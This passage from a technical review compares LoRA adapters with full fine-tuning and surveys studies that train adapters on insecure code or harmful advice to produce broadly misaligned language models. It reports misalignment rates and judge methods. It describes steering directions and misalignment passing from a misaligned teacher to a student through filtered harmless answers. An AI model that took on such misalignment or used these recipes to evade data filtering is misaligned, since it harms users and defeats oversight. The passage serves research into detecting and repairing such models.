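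The same was true of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Thinking Machines gave each expert its own adapter and divided the rank by eight, the number of experts active for each token.

One possible explanation is that a small training step on one example changes the model's prediction for another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, which measures how far the two gradients point the same way. Matrices with more weights contribute more terms to this product. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP matrices hold about 81% of the weights in each layer, so adapters that leave them out miss most of what full fine-tuning would do. Adapters on all the large matrices approximate full fine-tuning well, at least early in training.

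It is less clear whether attention adapters help once the MLP has adapters. Thinking Machines saw no benefit, but Dettmers and colleagues did, as did mlsquare, though the difference in its table is only 0.0034. Adapting both takes little memory and was never the worse choice in these comparisons, so it is the sensible default.

### The learning rate

Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. They fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from a model's family and its hidden size (the length of the vector passed between layers), and it gave a ratio of 9.8 regardless of hidden size. In the mlsquare table, the ratio is exactly ten at rank 256 but only about five at rank 1.

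In very short runs, the LoRA learning rate should be a higher multiple of the full fine-tuning rate. LoRA learns slowly at first because B starts at zero, and this phase takes up more of a short run. Thinking Machines suggest a multiple of about 15 for runs of fewer than roughly 100 steps, but describe the evidence as preliminary and partly anecdotal. One pass over 6,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 188 steps, so a typical safety study is near the boundary and should try several rates around ten times the full fine-tuning rate.

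Nobody has fully explained why the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A simple theoretical argument predicts a ratio equal to the hidden size divided by twice alpha, which would be 64 for Llama-3.1-8B with alpha at 32. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) suggests avoiding the problem by starting with B random and A at zero, and fixing the multiplier in front of BA at 1. In theory, the best learning rate then varies with the model's width as it does in full fine-tuning, so a researcher might be able to use the same rate for both.

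A poorly chosen learning rate can greatly reduce accuracy. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics problems and tested them on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Accuracy was 52.8% at a learning rate of 0.000001 and 75.5% at 0.0001. According to the Thinking Machines documentation, people often keep their full fine-tuning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly. In a safety study, this mistake could make LoRA look like a gentler form of fine-tuning when the adapter has only learned less from the data.

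### Alpha, rank and rs-LoRA

A learning rate is only meaningful alongside the multiplier in front of BA, which is alpha/r in standard LoRA. Dividing by r keeps the first update the same size, on average, at every rank.

Thinking Machines found that learning curves at different ranks were nearly identical early in training and separated later. Over full runs, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, and it was lower at rank 1. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports similar results when the LoRA update is divided by the rank r, with the best rates typically staying within a factor of two and being slightly lower at the smallest ranks. A researcher who tunes the learning rate at rank 32 can therefore keep it when moving to rank 8 or 128.

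This no longer holds under rs-LoRA, or rank-stabilised LoRA, which divides alpha by the square root of r. With alpha at 64, the multipliers are:

| Rank | LoRA (64/r) | rs-LoRA (64/√r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | 22.6 |
| 32 | 2 | 11.3 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 4 |

The square root makes sense under plain gradient descent. Write s for the multiplier, η for the learning rate and G for the gradient of the full matrix W. The gradient for B is sGAᵀ, so after one step B equals −ηsGAᵀ, and the change to the model is

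sBA = −ηs²GAᵀA

The product AᵀA is a sum of r terms and grows in proportion to r. To keep the change the same size at every rank, s²r must stay constant, so s must be proportional to 1/√r. But most people fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales each gradient by its typical size and cancels one of the two factors of s. The early change then grows with sr, and it stays constant across ranks if s is proportional to 1/r.

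With Adam, switching from LoRA to rs-LoRA at rank 32 makes the early changes to the model about 5.7 times larger if alpha and the learning rate stay the same. Two studies that both report rank 32, alpha 64 and the same learning rate may therefore have trained at quite different strengths if only one used rs-LoRA.

Dividing the learning rate by 5.7 restores the size of the early changes but does not make the two runs identical. Thinking Machines show that four settings (alpha, the initial size of A, and the learning rates of A and B) affect training only through two combinations. The first, alpha times the initial size of A times B's learning rate, sets the size of the early changes. The second, the initial size of A divided by A's learning rate, sets how many steps A needs to move well away from its random start. Dividing the learning rate by 5.7 to correct for rs-LoRA therefore means A needs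 5.7 times as many steps.

Supporters of a larger multiplier think that dividing by r holds back high-rank adapters. Studies cited by He and colleagues recommend setting alpha to twice the rank, which fixes the multiplier at 2, because a fixed alpha may lead even a large adapter to a low-rank solution. Others set alpha equal to the rank, which fixes the multiplier at 1. Biderman and colleagues searched over alpha and the learning rate jointly and found that twice the rank did best, but only marginally better than alpha equal to the rank. Thinking Machines used an alpha of 32 at every rank and could not improve on it. Any of these conventions can work if the researcher tunes the learning rate to match. A paper should report the rank, alpha, learning rate and scaling rule together.

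### Batch size

Large batches can put LoRA at a disadvantage to full fine-tuning. When Thinking Machines trained on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's loss fell further behind as the batch size grew. With batches of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training. Raising the rank did not help, so the cause is probably that training a product of two matrices works differently from training one matrix directly. Thinking Machines saw this effect only in some settings, and both methods did best with small batches.

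Two other studies found that LoRA was less accurate at large batch sizes, although neither compared it with full fine-tuning at the same batch sizes. In the mathematics experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 65.3% at a batch size of 256. They had not changed the learning rate, and a larger batch means fewer steps, so undertraining may explain the drop. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, retuned the learning rate for each batch size. The best accuracy of a 1-billion-weight Gemma model was still steady at about 20% only up to a batch size of 128, and declined from 256 upwards. The best learning rate rose from 0.0002 at a batch size of 16 to 0.0011 at 128.

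In its guide to reproducing Thinking Machines' results, Hugging Face advises keeping batch sizes below 32, though the original experiments don't establish such an exact limit. Small batches also suit a single GPU, which can process a few examples at a time and add up their gradients before each update.

### Reinforcement learning needs very little rank

Some studies train a model with rewards instead of example answers. In policy-gradient methods, the model samples several answers to a question, a scorer rewards them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer contributes one number, its advantage, which measures how far its score is above or below the average. Thinking Machines argue that an answer therefore gives the model only about one bit of information, even if it is thousands of tokens long.

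Their experiments support this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 answers each, which gives 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. A rank-1 adapter, with 2.6 million weights, has more than enough capacity for that, and it matched full fine-tuning to within the noise in the rewards. On a larger and harder dataset, LoRA at every rank they tried followed almost the same curve as full fine-tuning, and both methods produced models that wrote longer reasoning and went back to check their own work. The one-bit argument may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as methods that also train the model to predict its environment.

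Hugging Face reproduced the rank-1 result with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, over 500 steps, using a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. mlsquare found the same with Qwen3-1.7B in a 50-step run. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, describes one such run that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model for about $9. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning concentrates its updates in a small part of the network even when every weight is free to change, which is another reason to expect small adapters to suffice.

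Raising the rank may harm reinforcement learning. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that LoRA's performance stayed broadly stable at low ranks and then collapsed abruptly as the rank increased. The collapsed adapters had concentrated their changes in relatively few directions, although their rank allowed more. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately for each condition, but it is unclear how much of the disagreement this explains. Until this is resolved, a low rank is the safer choice for reinforcement learning, and a study that uses a high rank to imitate full fine-tuning should check that training remains stable.

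### Do newer kinds of adapter work better?

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA. LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A. PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest components of the original weight matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. LoRA-GA starts them from the gradient on a sample of the training data. DoRA splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and trains them separately. The papers introducing these methods often reported large gains, such as about 10% on GSM8K for PiSSA and 37.2% on commonsense reasoning for DoRA.

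Two comparisons from early 2026 suggest that much of this advantage came from poorly tuned baselines. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one had varied the learning rate, batch size and rank. They then tested LoRA and nine variants over a wide range of learning rates. The following accuracies are for the 1-billion-weight Gemma model on mathematics problems, at rank 128 and a batch size of 64:

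| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.00011 | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

Comparing LoRA and PiSSA at a single learning rate can mislead. At 0.00002, PiSSA scores about 50% higher than LoRA, but at 0.0011 LoRA scores much higher. When each method uses its best rate, their scores differ by 0.2 points, well within the variation between repeated runs. Across the main comparisons, on models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, the best results of all the methods were within two points of each other.

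The methods need different learning rates because the loss has different curvature at their starting points. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move, and where it is high, a large step overshoots. On a small Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues measured curvature about ten times higher at PiSSA's starting point than at LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower.

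He et al. reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 runs with 20 variants. On GSM8K at the lowest learning rate, LoRA-GA beat LoRA by 11 points. With each method at its best learning rate, the top variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59%, compared with 75.51% for LoRA. They used a single random seed, so the 0.08-point difference is not meaningful. Some variants also need more memory. DoRA raised peak memory from 30 GB to 53 GB in their tests, although gradient checkpointing can reduce the difference.

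There are some exceptions. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, DoRA beat LoRA by about one point at rank 8. They also mention LoRA-One, which they did not test; its inventors reported a gain of about 2% after a thorough search over learning rates. In reinforcement learning, Kazakov and Javat found DoRA stable over a wider range of settings than LoRA. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) describes the behaviour of LoRA and its variants as less well understood in that setting. For supervised training on a small dataset, plain LoRA with a well-chosen learning rate is hard to beat on accuracy. Lee and colleagues caution that accuracy is not the only criterion, since some variants may better preserve what the model knew before fine-tuning.

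## How does an adapter change a model differently from full fine-tuning?

A LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model can score equally well on the training task and still differ in other ways. LoRA usually preserves more of the model's old abilities, though a high learning rate can reverse this. LoRA also concentrates its change to the weight matrices in a few strong directions, while full fine-tuning spreads it thinly over hundreds. Most of the evidence is about lost abilities, with much less about harmful behaviour.

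### What a model forgets while it learns

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they used raw text (up to 20 billion tokens) and a set of instructions with answers (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for mathematics). They tested adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the attention and MLP matrices, and tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

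They tested the new skill with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, or GSM8K. To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The table gives the best new-task score for each method. The old-ability scores can come from a different point in training from the new-task scores. The LoRA figures are for rank 256 except where marked.

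| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Old abilities, full | Old abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning from raw text, and at low rank it also learned less from code instructions (35.8% at rank 16 after four passes). It forgot much less than full fine-tuning after training on code, but only slightly less after training on mathematics. In 50 attempts at the same problem, the original model wrote the most distinct programs, LoRA models wrote fewer, and fully fine-tuned models wrote the fewest.

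The 2025 results from Thinking Machines suggest that when LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning, the reason may only be that the adapter lacked capacity for the data. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million weights, which at two bits each could store 1.3 billion bits, far too few for 20 billion tokens of raw text. The gap at rank 64 on code instructions is harder to explain by capacity, since that adapter has 160 million weights for 73 million tokens. But that gap is in HumanEval scores, which count working programs, and two models with similar loss may not write equally good programs.

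Thinking Machines measured loss on the new task and did not test what their models had forgotten, so their results can't be used to judge the claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) challenged that claim in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. When they compared the methods at the learning rate best for the new task, they reproduced the result of Biderman and colleagues. But once they included other learning rates and checkpoints saved during training, they found, for every LoRA checkpoint, a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This held for GPT-2 on three kinds of data and for Llama-2-7B on mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. Liu and colleagues did not test Llama-2-7B on code, where LoRA's advantage had been clearest.

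Results from other comparisons differ on how much LoRA reduces forgetting. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on satellite images. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy and LoRA 95.2%, but the fully fine-tuned model kept only 41.2% of its accuracy on everyday objects, while the LoRA model kept 86.4%. The gap was much smaller in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), where a small Qwen model learned to answer 168 new MMLU questions with either method and forgot 188 old ones after full fine-tuning and 176 after LoRA. However, that experiment put adapters only on the attention matrices and used plain gradient descent at one shared learning rate, which differs from normal practice.

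LoRA probably causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning when each is run at its usual settings. That may be enough for a researcher choosing between them, but it does not show that low rank itself protects old abilities, since a lower learning rate in full fine-tuning can also reduce forgetting.

### The shape of the change

The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes it possible to see how each method changes a weight matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

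W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A matrix of rank r is a sum of r pieces, so a rank-8 adapter can add at most eight. Each piece measures how far the input points in a direction v, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ, and adds that much of a direction u to the output. The u's and v's are called singular vectors. The u's are all at right angles to one another, as are the v's.

Biderman and colleagues used the SVD to split ΔW, the total change that full fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, into rank-one pieces. After training on raw code, the number of pieces needed to account for 90% of the change was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. They cautioned that a low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning does not find it, and that the rank of ΔW might be lower after training on instructions.

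Later measurements suggest that full fine-tuning makes high-rank changes in shorter runs too. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found the change spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. They measured spread differently from Biderman and colleagues, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

The methods can also differ in which matrices they change. Adapters normally leave the embedding table and output matrix alone, whereas full fine-tuning changes both. In the reinforcement-learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA left both matrices unchanged, and its overall change to the weights was about a seventh as large as full fine-tuning's.

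### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024, since revised) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They found that full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing singular vectors with the largest singular values. LoRA often added new vectors, also with large singular values, that resembled none of the original ones. They called these *intruder dimensions*.

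To count intruders, the researchers decompose the original and fine-tuned versions of each matrix and take the ten strongest pieces of the fine-tuned one. They compare each piece's output direction u with every output direction in the original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A piece counts as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. A model's total is the sum over its matrices.

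A direction can be new, meaning that it has low similarity to every original direction, even though the original directions span the whole space. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, an even mixture of all 4,096 original directions has a similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

As a hypothetical example of why concentration matters, suppose the original matrix's largest singular value is 5 and training makes a change of total size 10 (the square root of the sum of the change's squared singular values). If the whole change lies in one new direction, that direction becomes the strongest in the matrix. If the change is spread evenly over 400 directions, each has a singular value of only 10/√400 = 0.5, so the strongest original directions remain the strongest.

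Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders in the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained, and in RoBERTa, a small language model that they fine-tuned on six classification tasks. Several settings affected the count:

- **Rank.** Llama adapters had intruders at ranks up to 256, while a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. In RoBERTa they largely disappeared by rank 64.
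- **Alpha.** This held when alpha was twice the rank. With alpha fixed at 8, even high-rank RoBERTa adapters had intruders, and they forgot more despite similar accuracy on the training task.
- **Learning rate.** Higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.
- **Amount of data.** At rank 8, smaller training sets produced fewer intruders, so a typical safety dataset may produce relatively few.

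In the Llama models trained on code instructions, however, Shuttleworth and colleagues found similar numbers of intruders with LoRA and full fine-tuning when they looked beyond the ten strongest pieces. They suggest that code is so different from ordinary text that both methods have to make large changes.

### Do the intruders cause the forgetting?

In RoBERTa, the number of intruders tracked forgetting almost perfectly across learning rates and training times (a rank correlation of 0.97). The correlation was weaker in Llama, at 0.59. A correlation could simply mean that heavier training produces more of both, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also altered the intruders directly. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor λ, where 1 means no change and 0 means removal:

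W_new = W_tuned + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text like the model's pretraining data. These are the percentage changes for the Llama models:

| Adapter | Task accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Task accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rank 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Mathematics, rank 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
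| Code, rank 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code, rank 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Shrinking the intruders slightly removed some of the forgetting with little loss in task performance. In RoBERTa, shrinking neighbouring pieces from the original model made forgetting worse, so the benefit does not come from shrinking just any strong piece. This is good evidence that intruders cause part of the forgetting. In Llama, however, more than half of the forgetting remained in every case, which is hard to reconcile with Shuttleworth and colleagues' stronger claim that LoRA's forgetting is vastly localized to intruders. Some of the remainder may come from weaker intruders, since the researchers altered only one per matrix.

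Xie and Alanwar have since found intruders in newer models. They saw almost none after full fine-tuning, but the number after LoRA depended heavily on the model family. With rank-256 adapters and the same training recipe, intruders appeared in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama, and none in OLMo-2. Halving the learning rate on Mistral reduced the share to 27% and cut the rise in perplexity on ordinary text from 4.71 to 1.12, while the score on mathematics problems went up slightly.

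Their results disagree with those of Shuttleworth and colleagues about rank. On Mistral, the share of matrices with intruders rose with rank, from 49% at the lowest rank tested to 91% at rank 256. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered RoBERTa's learning rate as they raised rank and alpha. A higher rank therefore doesn't reliably prevent intruders. The preprint's results warrant some caution because most configurations were run only once and the reference list gives the wrong co-authors for Shuttleworth's paper.

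The number of intruders is also a limited measure of damage because, as *VeFA* (2025) notes, it doesn't determine how much of a matrix's change they carry. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six adapter methods, with a tuned learning rate for each, and restored different groups of singular components to their original state. For all six methods, restoring the strongest original components reduced forgetting the most on average. Plain LoRA most consistently showed the least forgetting, while PiSSA often showed more, even when its task scores were competitive.

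### Training more than once

Many safety studies fine-tune a model twice. Askin and colleagues, for instance, first made their models misaligned and then tried to repair them. Intruder dimensions could accumulate across these rounds of fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter before starting the next, and found that performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low rank.

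Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, reported the opposite. Over four tasks, a similar model forgot 19.9% on average with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But Pandey trained both with the same learning rate, which suited full fine-tuning, and put rank-8 adapters on only two attention matrices. The LoRA models also ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. Their low forgetting may therefore reflect how little they had learned.

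*GAIN* (2026) supports the idea that damage accumulates over successive rounds of LoRA. At a learning rate where one round caused almost no forgetting, eight rounds on different subjects raised average forgetting to 10.2%. Forgetting after two rounds is probably much closer to the one-round result, but an adapter that looks harmless after one round could still affect the next.

### Agreement on the task and off it

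Training examples affect how a model answers similar inputs much more directly than how it answers other inputs. Behaviour on those other inputs depends more on the starting model and the path that training takes, so this is where LoRA and full fine-tuning are least certain to give the same results. A company training a model to write clinical notes would want to keep changes on other inputs small, but a study of emergent misalignment measures those changes.

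Matching the two methods on task accuracy does not solve this problem, because two adapters with the same accuracy can still forget different amounts, as happened in the RoBERTa runs with different alphas. Learning rate can matter as much as the choice of method. In the CLIP experiments, the accuracy that full fine-tuning preserved fell from 55.0% at the lowest learning rate to 3.7% at the highest.

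Safety classifiers can score well on familiar data but still make many errors on other prompts. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small models to recognise unsafe prompts. With both learning rates tuned, LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate on the encoder model when the test prompts came from the same source as the training data. But the trained models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for a larger model that was only given instructions.

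Forgetting is also an imperfect guide to misalignment. A model can lose some common sense without becoming malicious, or keep its benchmark scores while starting to give harmful advice. In Drake and Eberstadt's comparison, LoRA produced about ten times as much misalignment as full fine-tuning, even though LoRA generally preserves old abilities better.

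## How are adapters used to build misaligned models, and what has been found?

In most open studies of emergent misalignment, researchers train an adapter, usually of rank 32, on several thousand examples of a single kind of bad behaviour, then ask the model about unrelated things and count the harmful answers. This method produces misalignment in many open models, and models trained on different harmful topics seem to misbehave partly through the same internal components. But the usual misalignment rate shows little about which behaviours have changed, and most of the results from 2026 come from one training run per condition.

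### One experiment from start to finish

Betley and colleagues set the pattern with their open-model experiment, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a chat model specialised for programming, on the 6,000 insecure-code examples described earlier. The examples include database queries that an attacker can hijack, and they are covertly harmful because the answers never mention such flaws. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Betley and colleagues trained a rank-32 rs-LoRA adapter on all the model's linear layers and used its normal chat format.

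The control is a second model trained in the same way on 6,000 examples of secure code. If both models misbehave, the cause is probably fine-tuning on code in general. In Drake and Eberstadt's own experiment on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, which used the chat format, 2.1% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and almost none were after fine-tuning on secure code.

Drake and Eberstadt describe the two datasets as different answers to the same requests, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they share less than 5% of their prompts. Betley and colleagues also built a stricter control, in which users ask for the same insecure code for an explicitly educational purpose. Training on the controls did not produce broad misalignment, which suggests that the intent implied by the data matters as well as the code.

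After training, the researchers ask each model eight open-ended questions, none of them about code, and sample many answers to each. Another language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and separately for coherence. According to the judge prompts printed in *An Emergent Mirage*, a completely wrong answer can still score 100 for coherence if it shows that the model understood the question. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from a damaged model out of the count.

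Drake and Eberstadt repeated the recipe on the same model and sampled 400 answers. Roughly 288 were coherent, and about 19 of those were misaligned, a rate of 6.6% (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%), compared with the original 4.7%. Including incoherent answers in the denominator lowers their rate to 4.8%. A rate this low is hard to measure precisely, and a treatment that halved it would remove only nine or ten misaligned answers.

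The judge is another source of uncertainty. Drake and Eberstadt used an open Qwen3 model to avoid the cost of a commercial one, and on 678 answers it agreed with GPT-4o about misalignment 97.8% of the time. But Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which rescoring identical answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changed the misalignment rate. The prompt format also affects the rate, which more than halved in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment when they switched from a plain-text template to the chat format.

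### From hidden flaws to openly bad advice

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the effect easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They replaced insecure code with overtly harmful text: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. The medical dataset has 7,049 examples and a matched set of good answers. The other two have 6,000 examples each and no released harmless versions.

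These datasets have a strong effect even on small models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained a rank-32 adapter on each dataset for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is about a tenth the size of the model Betley and colleagues used. They asked 168 questions on other topics and sampled eight answers to each. The misalignment rate was 26.8% after training on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice. These rates are conservative because answers needed a coherence score of at least 70 to count as misaligned, and incoherent answers stayed in the denominator. However, the questions differ from the original eight.

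Bad advice also seems to cause broad misalignment at a lower share of the training data than incorrect code does. Drake and Eberstadt cite experiments by Miles Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. About 75% of the code had to be incorrect before the model became broadly misaligned, compared with about 25% of the health advice.

Turner and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with full fine-tuning on their text datasets, so it does not always depend on using an adapter, though the choice of method matters much more for insecure code. They also showed that a single rank-1 adapter can be enough to cause it.

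### What a rank-1 adapter makes visible

At rank 1, the matrix B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ. The adapted layer computes

W'x = Wx + alpha (aᵀx) b

A rank-1 adapter adds the vector b to the layer's output, scaled by the number aᵀx. A researcher can record this number for each token to see which text activates the adapter, then study b to learn what the adapter does in response. By comparison, rank-32 adapters on all seven matrices in each of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers contain 10,752 such pairs of directions, and those in earlier layers change the inputs to later ones.

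A rank-1 adapter also has very few weights. The last MLP matrix in each layer of Qwen2.5-14B has 13,824 inputs and 5,120 outputs, so a rank-1 adapter on it has 18,944 weights, compared with nearly 15 billion in the whole model. *An Emergent Mirage*, which follows the rank-1 set-up of Turner and colleagues, sets alpha to 256, a large multiplier that probably helps such a small adapter have a noticeable effect.

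The success of a rank-1 adapter shows that a change in one direction can be enough to cause broad misalignment. Larger adapters may work differently, because they can make changes in more than one direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues provided evidence on this question in a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found similar misalignment directions in independently fine-tuned models and used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

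Researchers can find such a direction without a rank-1 adapter. They average the model's internal activations over misaligned answers, do the same for aligned answers, and subtract one average from the other. If v is the resulting vector, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from an activation h while the model is writing:

h' = h − (hᵀv)v

Adding a multiple of v instead pushes the model towards misalignment.

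Drake and Eberstadt tried both interventions on Qwen2.5 models. In a model trained on overtly harmful data, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut the misalignment rate from 21% to 10%. Transplanting a direction into a model that shared only its pretraining with the source raised the rate to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. These results support the idea of a shared direction that affects behaviour, but about half of the misalignment remained after a model's own direction was removed.

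Interfering with the misalignment direction during training has had mixed results. Drake and Eberstadt describe experiments by Casademunt and colleagues, who blocked selected directions while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code and reduced misalignment about tenfold. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to 50%, with an increase in all three random seeds. They suggest that a model learning covertly harmful code uses the direction as a shortcut but can learn the task without it, whereas overtly harmful advice changes the model in a more distributed way.

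### Four studies from 2026

Later work has tested how far this picture holds. The main settings were:

| Study | Models | Harmful training data | Adapter | Learning rate | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Emergent Mirage* | Qwen2.5-14B | Financial advice | Rank 1, alpha 256; rank 32, alpha 64 | 0.00002; 0.00001 | Not stated |
| Askin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-3-7B | 12 sets of 4,100 examples | Rank 32, alpha 64, rs-LoRA | 0.0001 | One |
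| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B | Medical, financial and sports advice | Rank 32, alpha 64, rs-LoRA | 0.00001 | One |
| Domingues and colleagues | Eight models, 4 to 70 billion weights | 13 datasets | Rank 32, alpha 64, rs-LoRA | 0.00001 | One |

The studies use similar ranks and alphas but differ greatly in training strength. Askin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher than the other studies did at rank 32, so a higher misalignment rate in their models may partly reflect heavier training. Each of their runs took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100- or H200-class GPU.

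### Misalignment follows the kind of request

Askin and colleagues tested every misaligned model on all twelve combinations of topic and request. The kind of request in the training data made much more difference than the topic. For OLMo-3-7B, these were the average misalignment rates across the twelve test sets:

| Training data grouped by | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Request | Tutoring 62.7%, advice 52.3%, critique 46.7%, summarization 24.2% |
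| Topic | Finance 47.9%, medicine 46.1%, sports 45.5% |

The rates count incoherent answers in the denominator but exclude refusals. They also include test questions of the same kind as the training data, so they are not comparable with rates on Betley's eight questions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human labels on 88% to 96% of answers, depending on the kind of request.

Misalignment was usually strongest when the test request was the same kind as the training request. A model trained to give bad tutoring in medicine, for example, would tend to give bad tutoring in finance too. Training on bad tutoring also strongly affected the model's advice, and vice versa, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do.

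Askin and colleagues tested the pattern in a fully controlled setting by training a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, and they arbitrarily labelled one as misaligned. After they trained the model to give that answer for one task in one domain, the rate of that answer rose by 84 to 93 percentage points on the same task in all five domains. On a task with a very different structure, the rate hardly changed. The sequences have no harmful meaning, so the experiment tests how a trained behaviour spreads, not why a chat model becomes malicious.

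These results make it hard to describe a model with a single broad misalignment rate. Similar models can show different rates in two studies because one uses requests for advice and the other uses requests for summaries. Askin and colleagues also found higher rates on individual questions that leave more room for an answer that is both coherent and harmful, such as an open question about a risky decision.

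A model can become misaligned even when its training data contains no visible harm. Askin and colleagues also used a misaligned model as a teacher for a copy of the original model. The teacher answered harmless questions, and the student was trained with a rank-32 adapter on the answers that scored at least 60 for both alignment and coherence. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average misalignment rate was 52.1% for the teachers and 29.8% for the students. The students' rate was 41.2% when they instead wrote their own answers and learned only from the probability the teacher assigned to each token. Filtering harmful examples out of a dataset may therefore not stop misalignment from passing between closely related models.

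### Can good data undo the damage?

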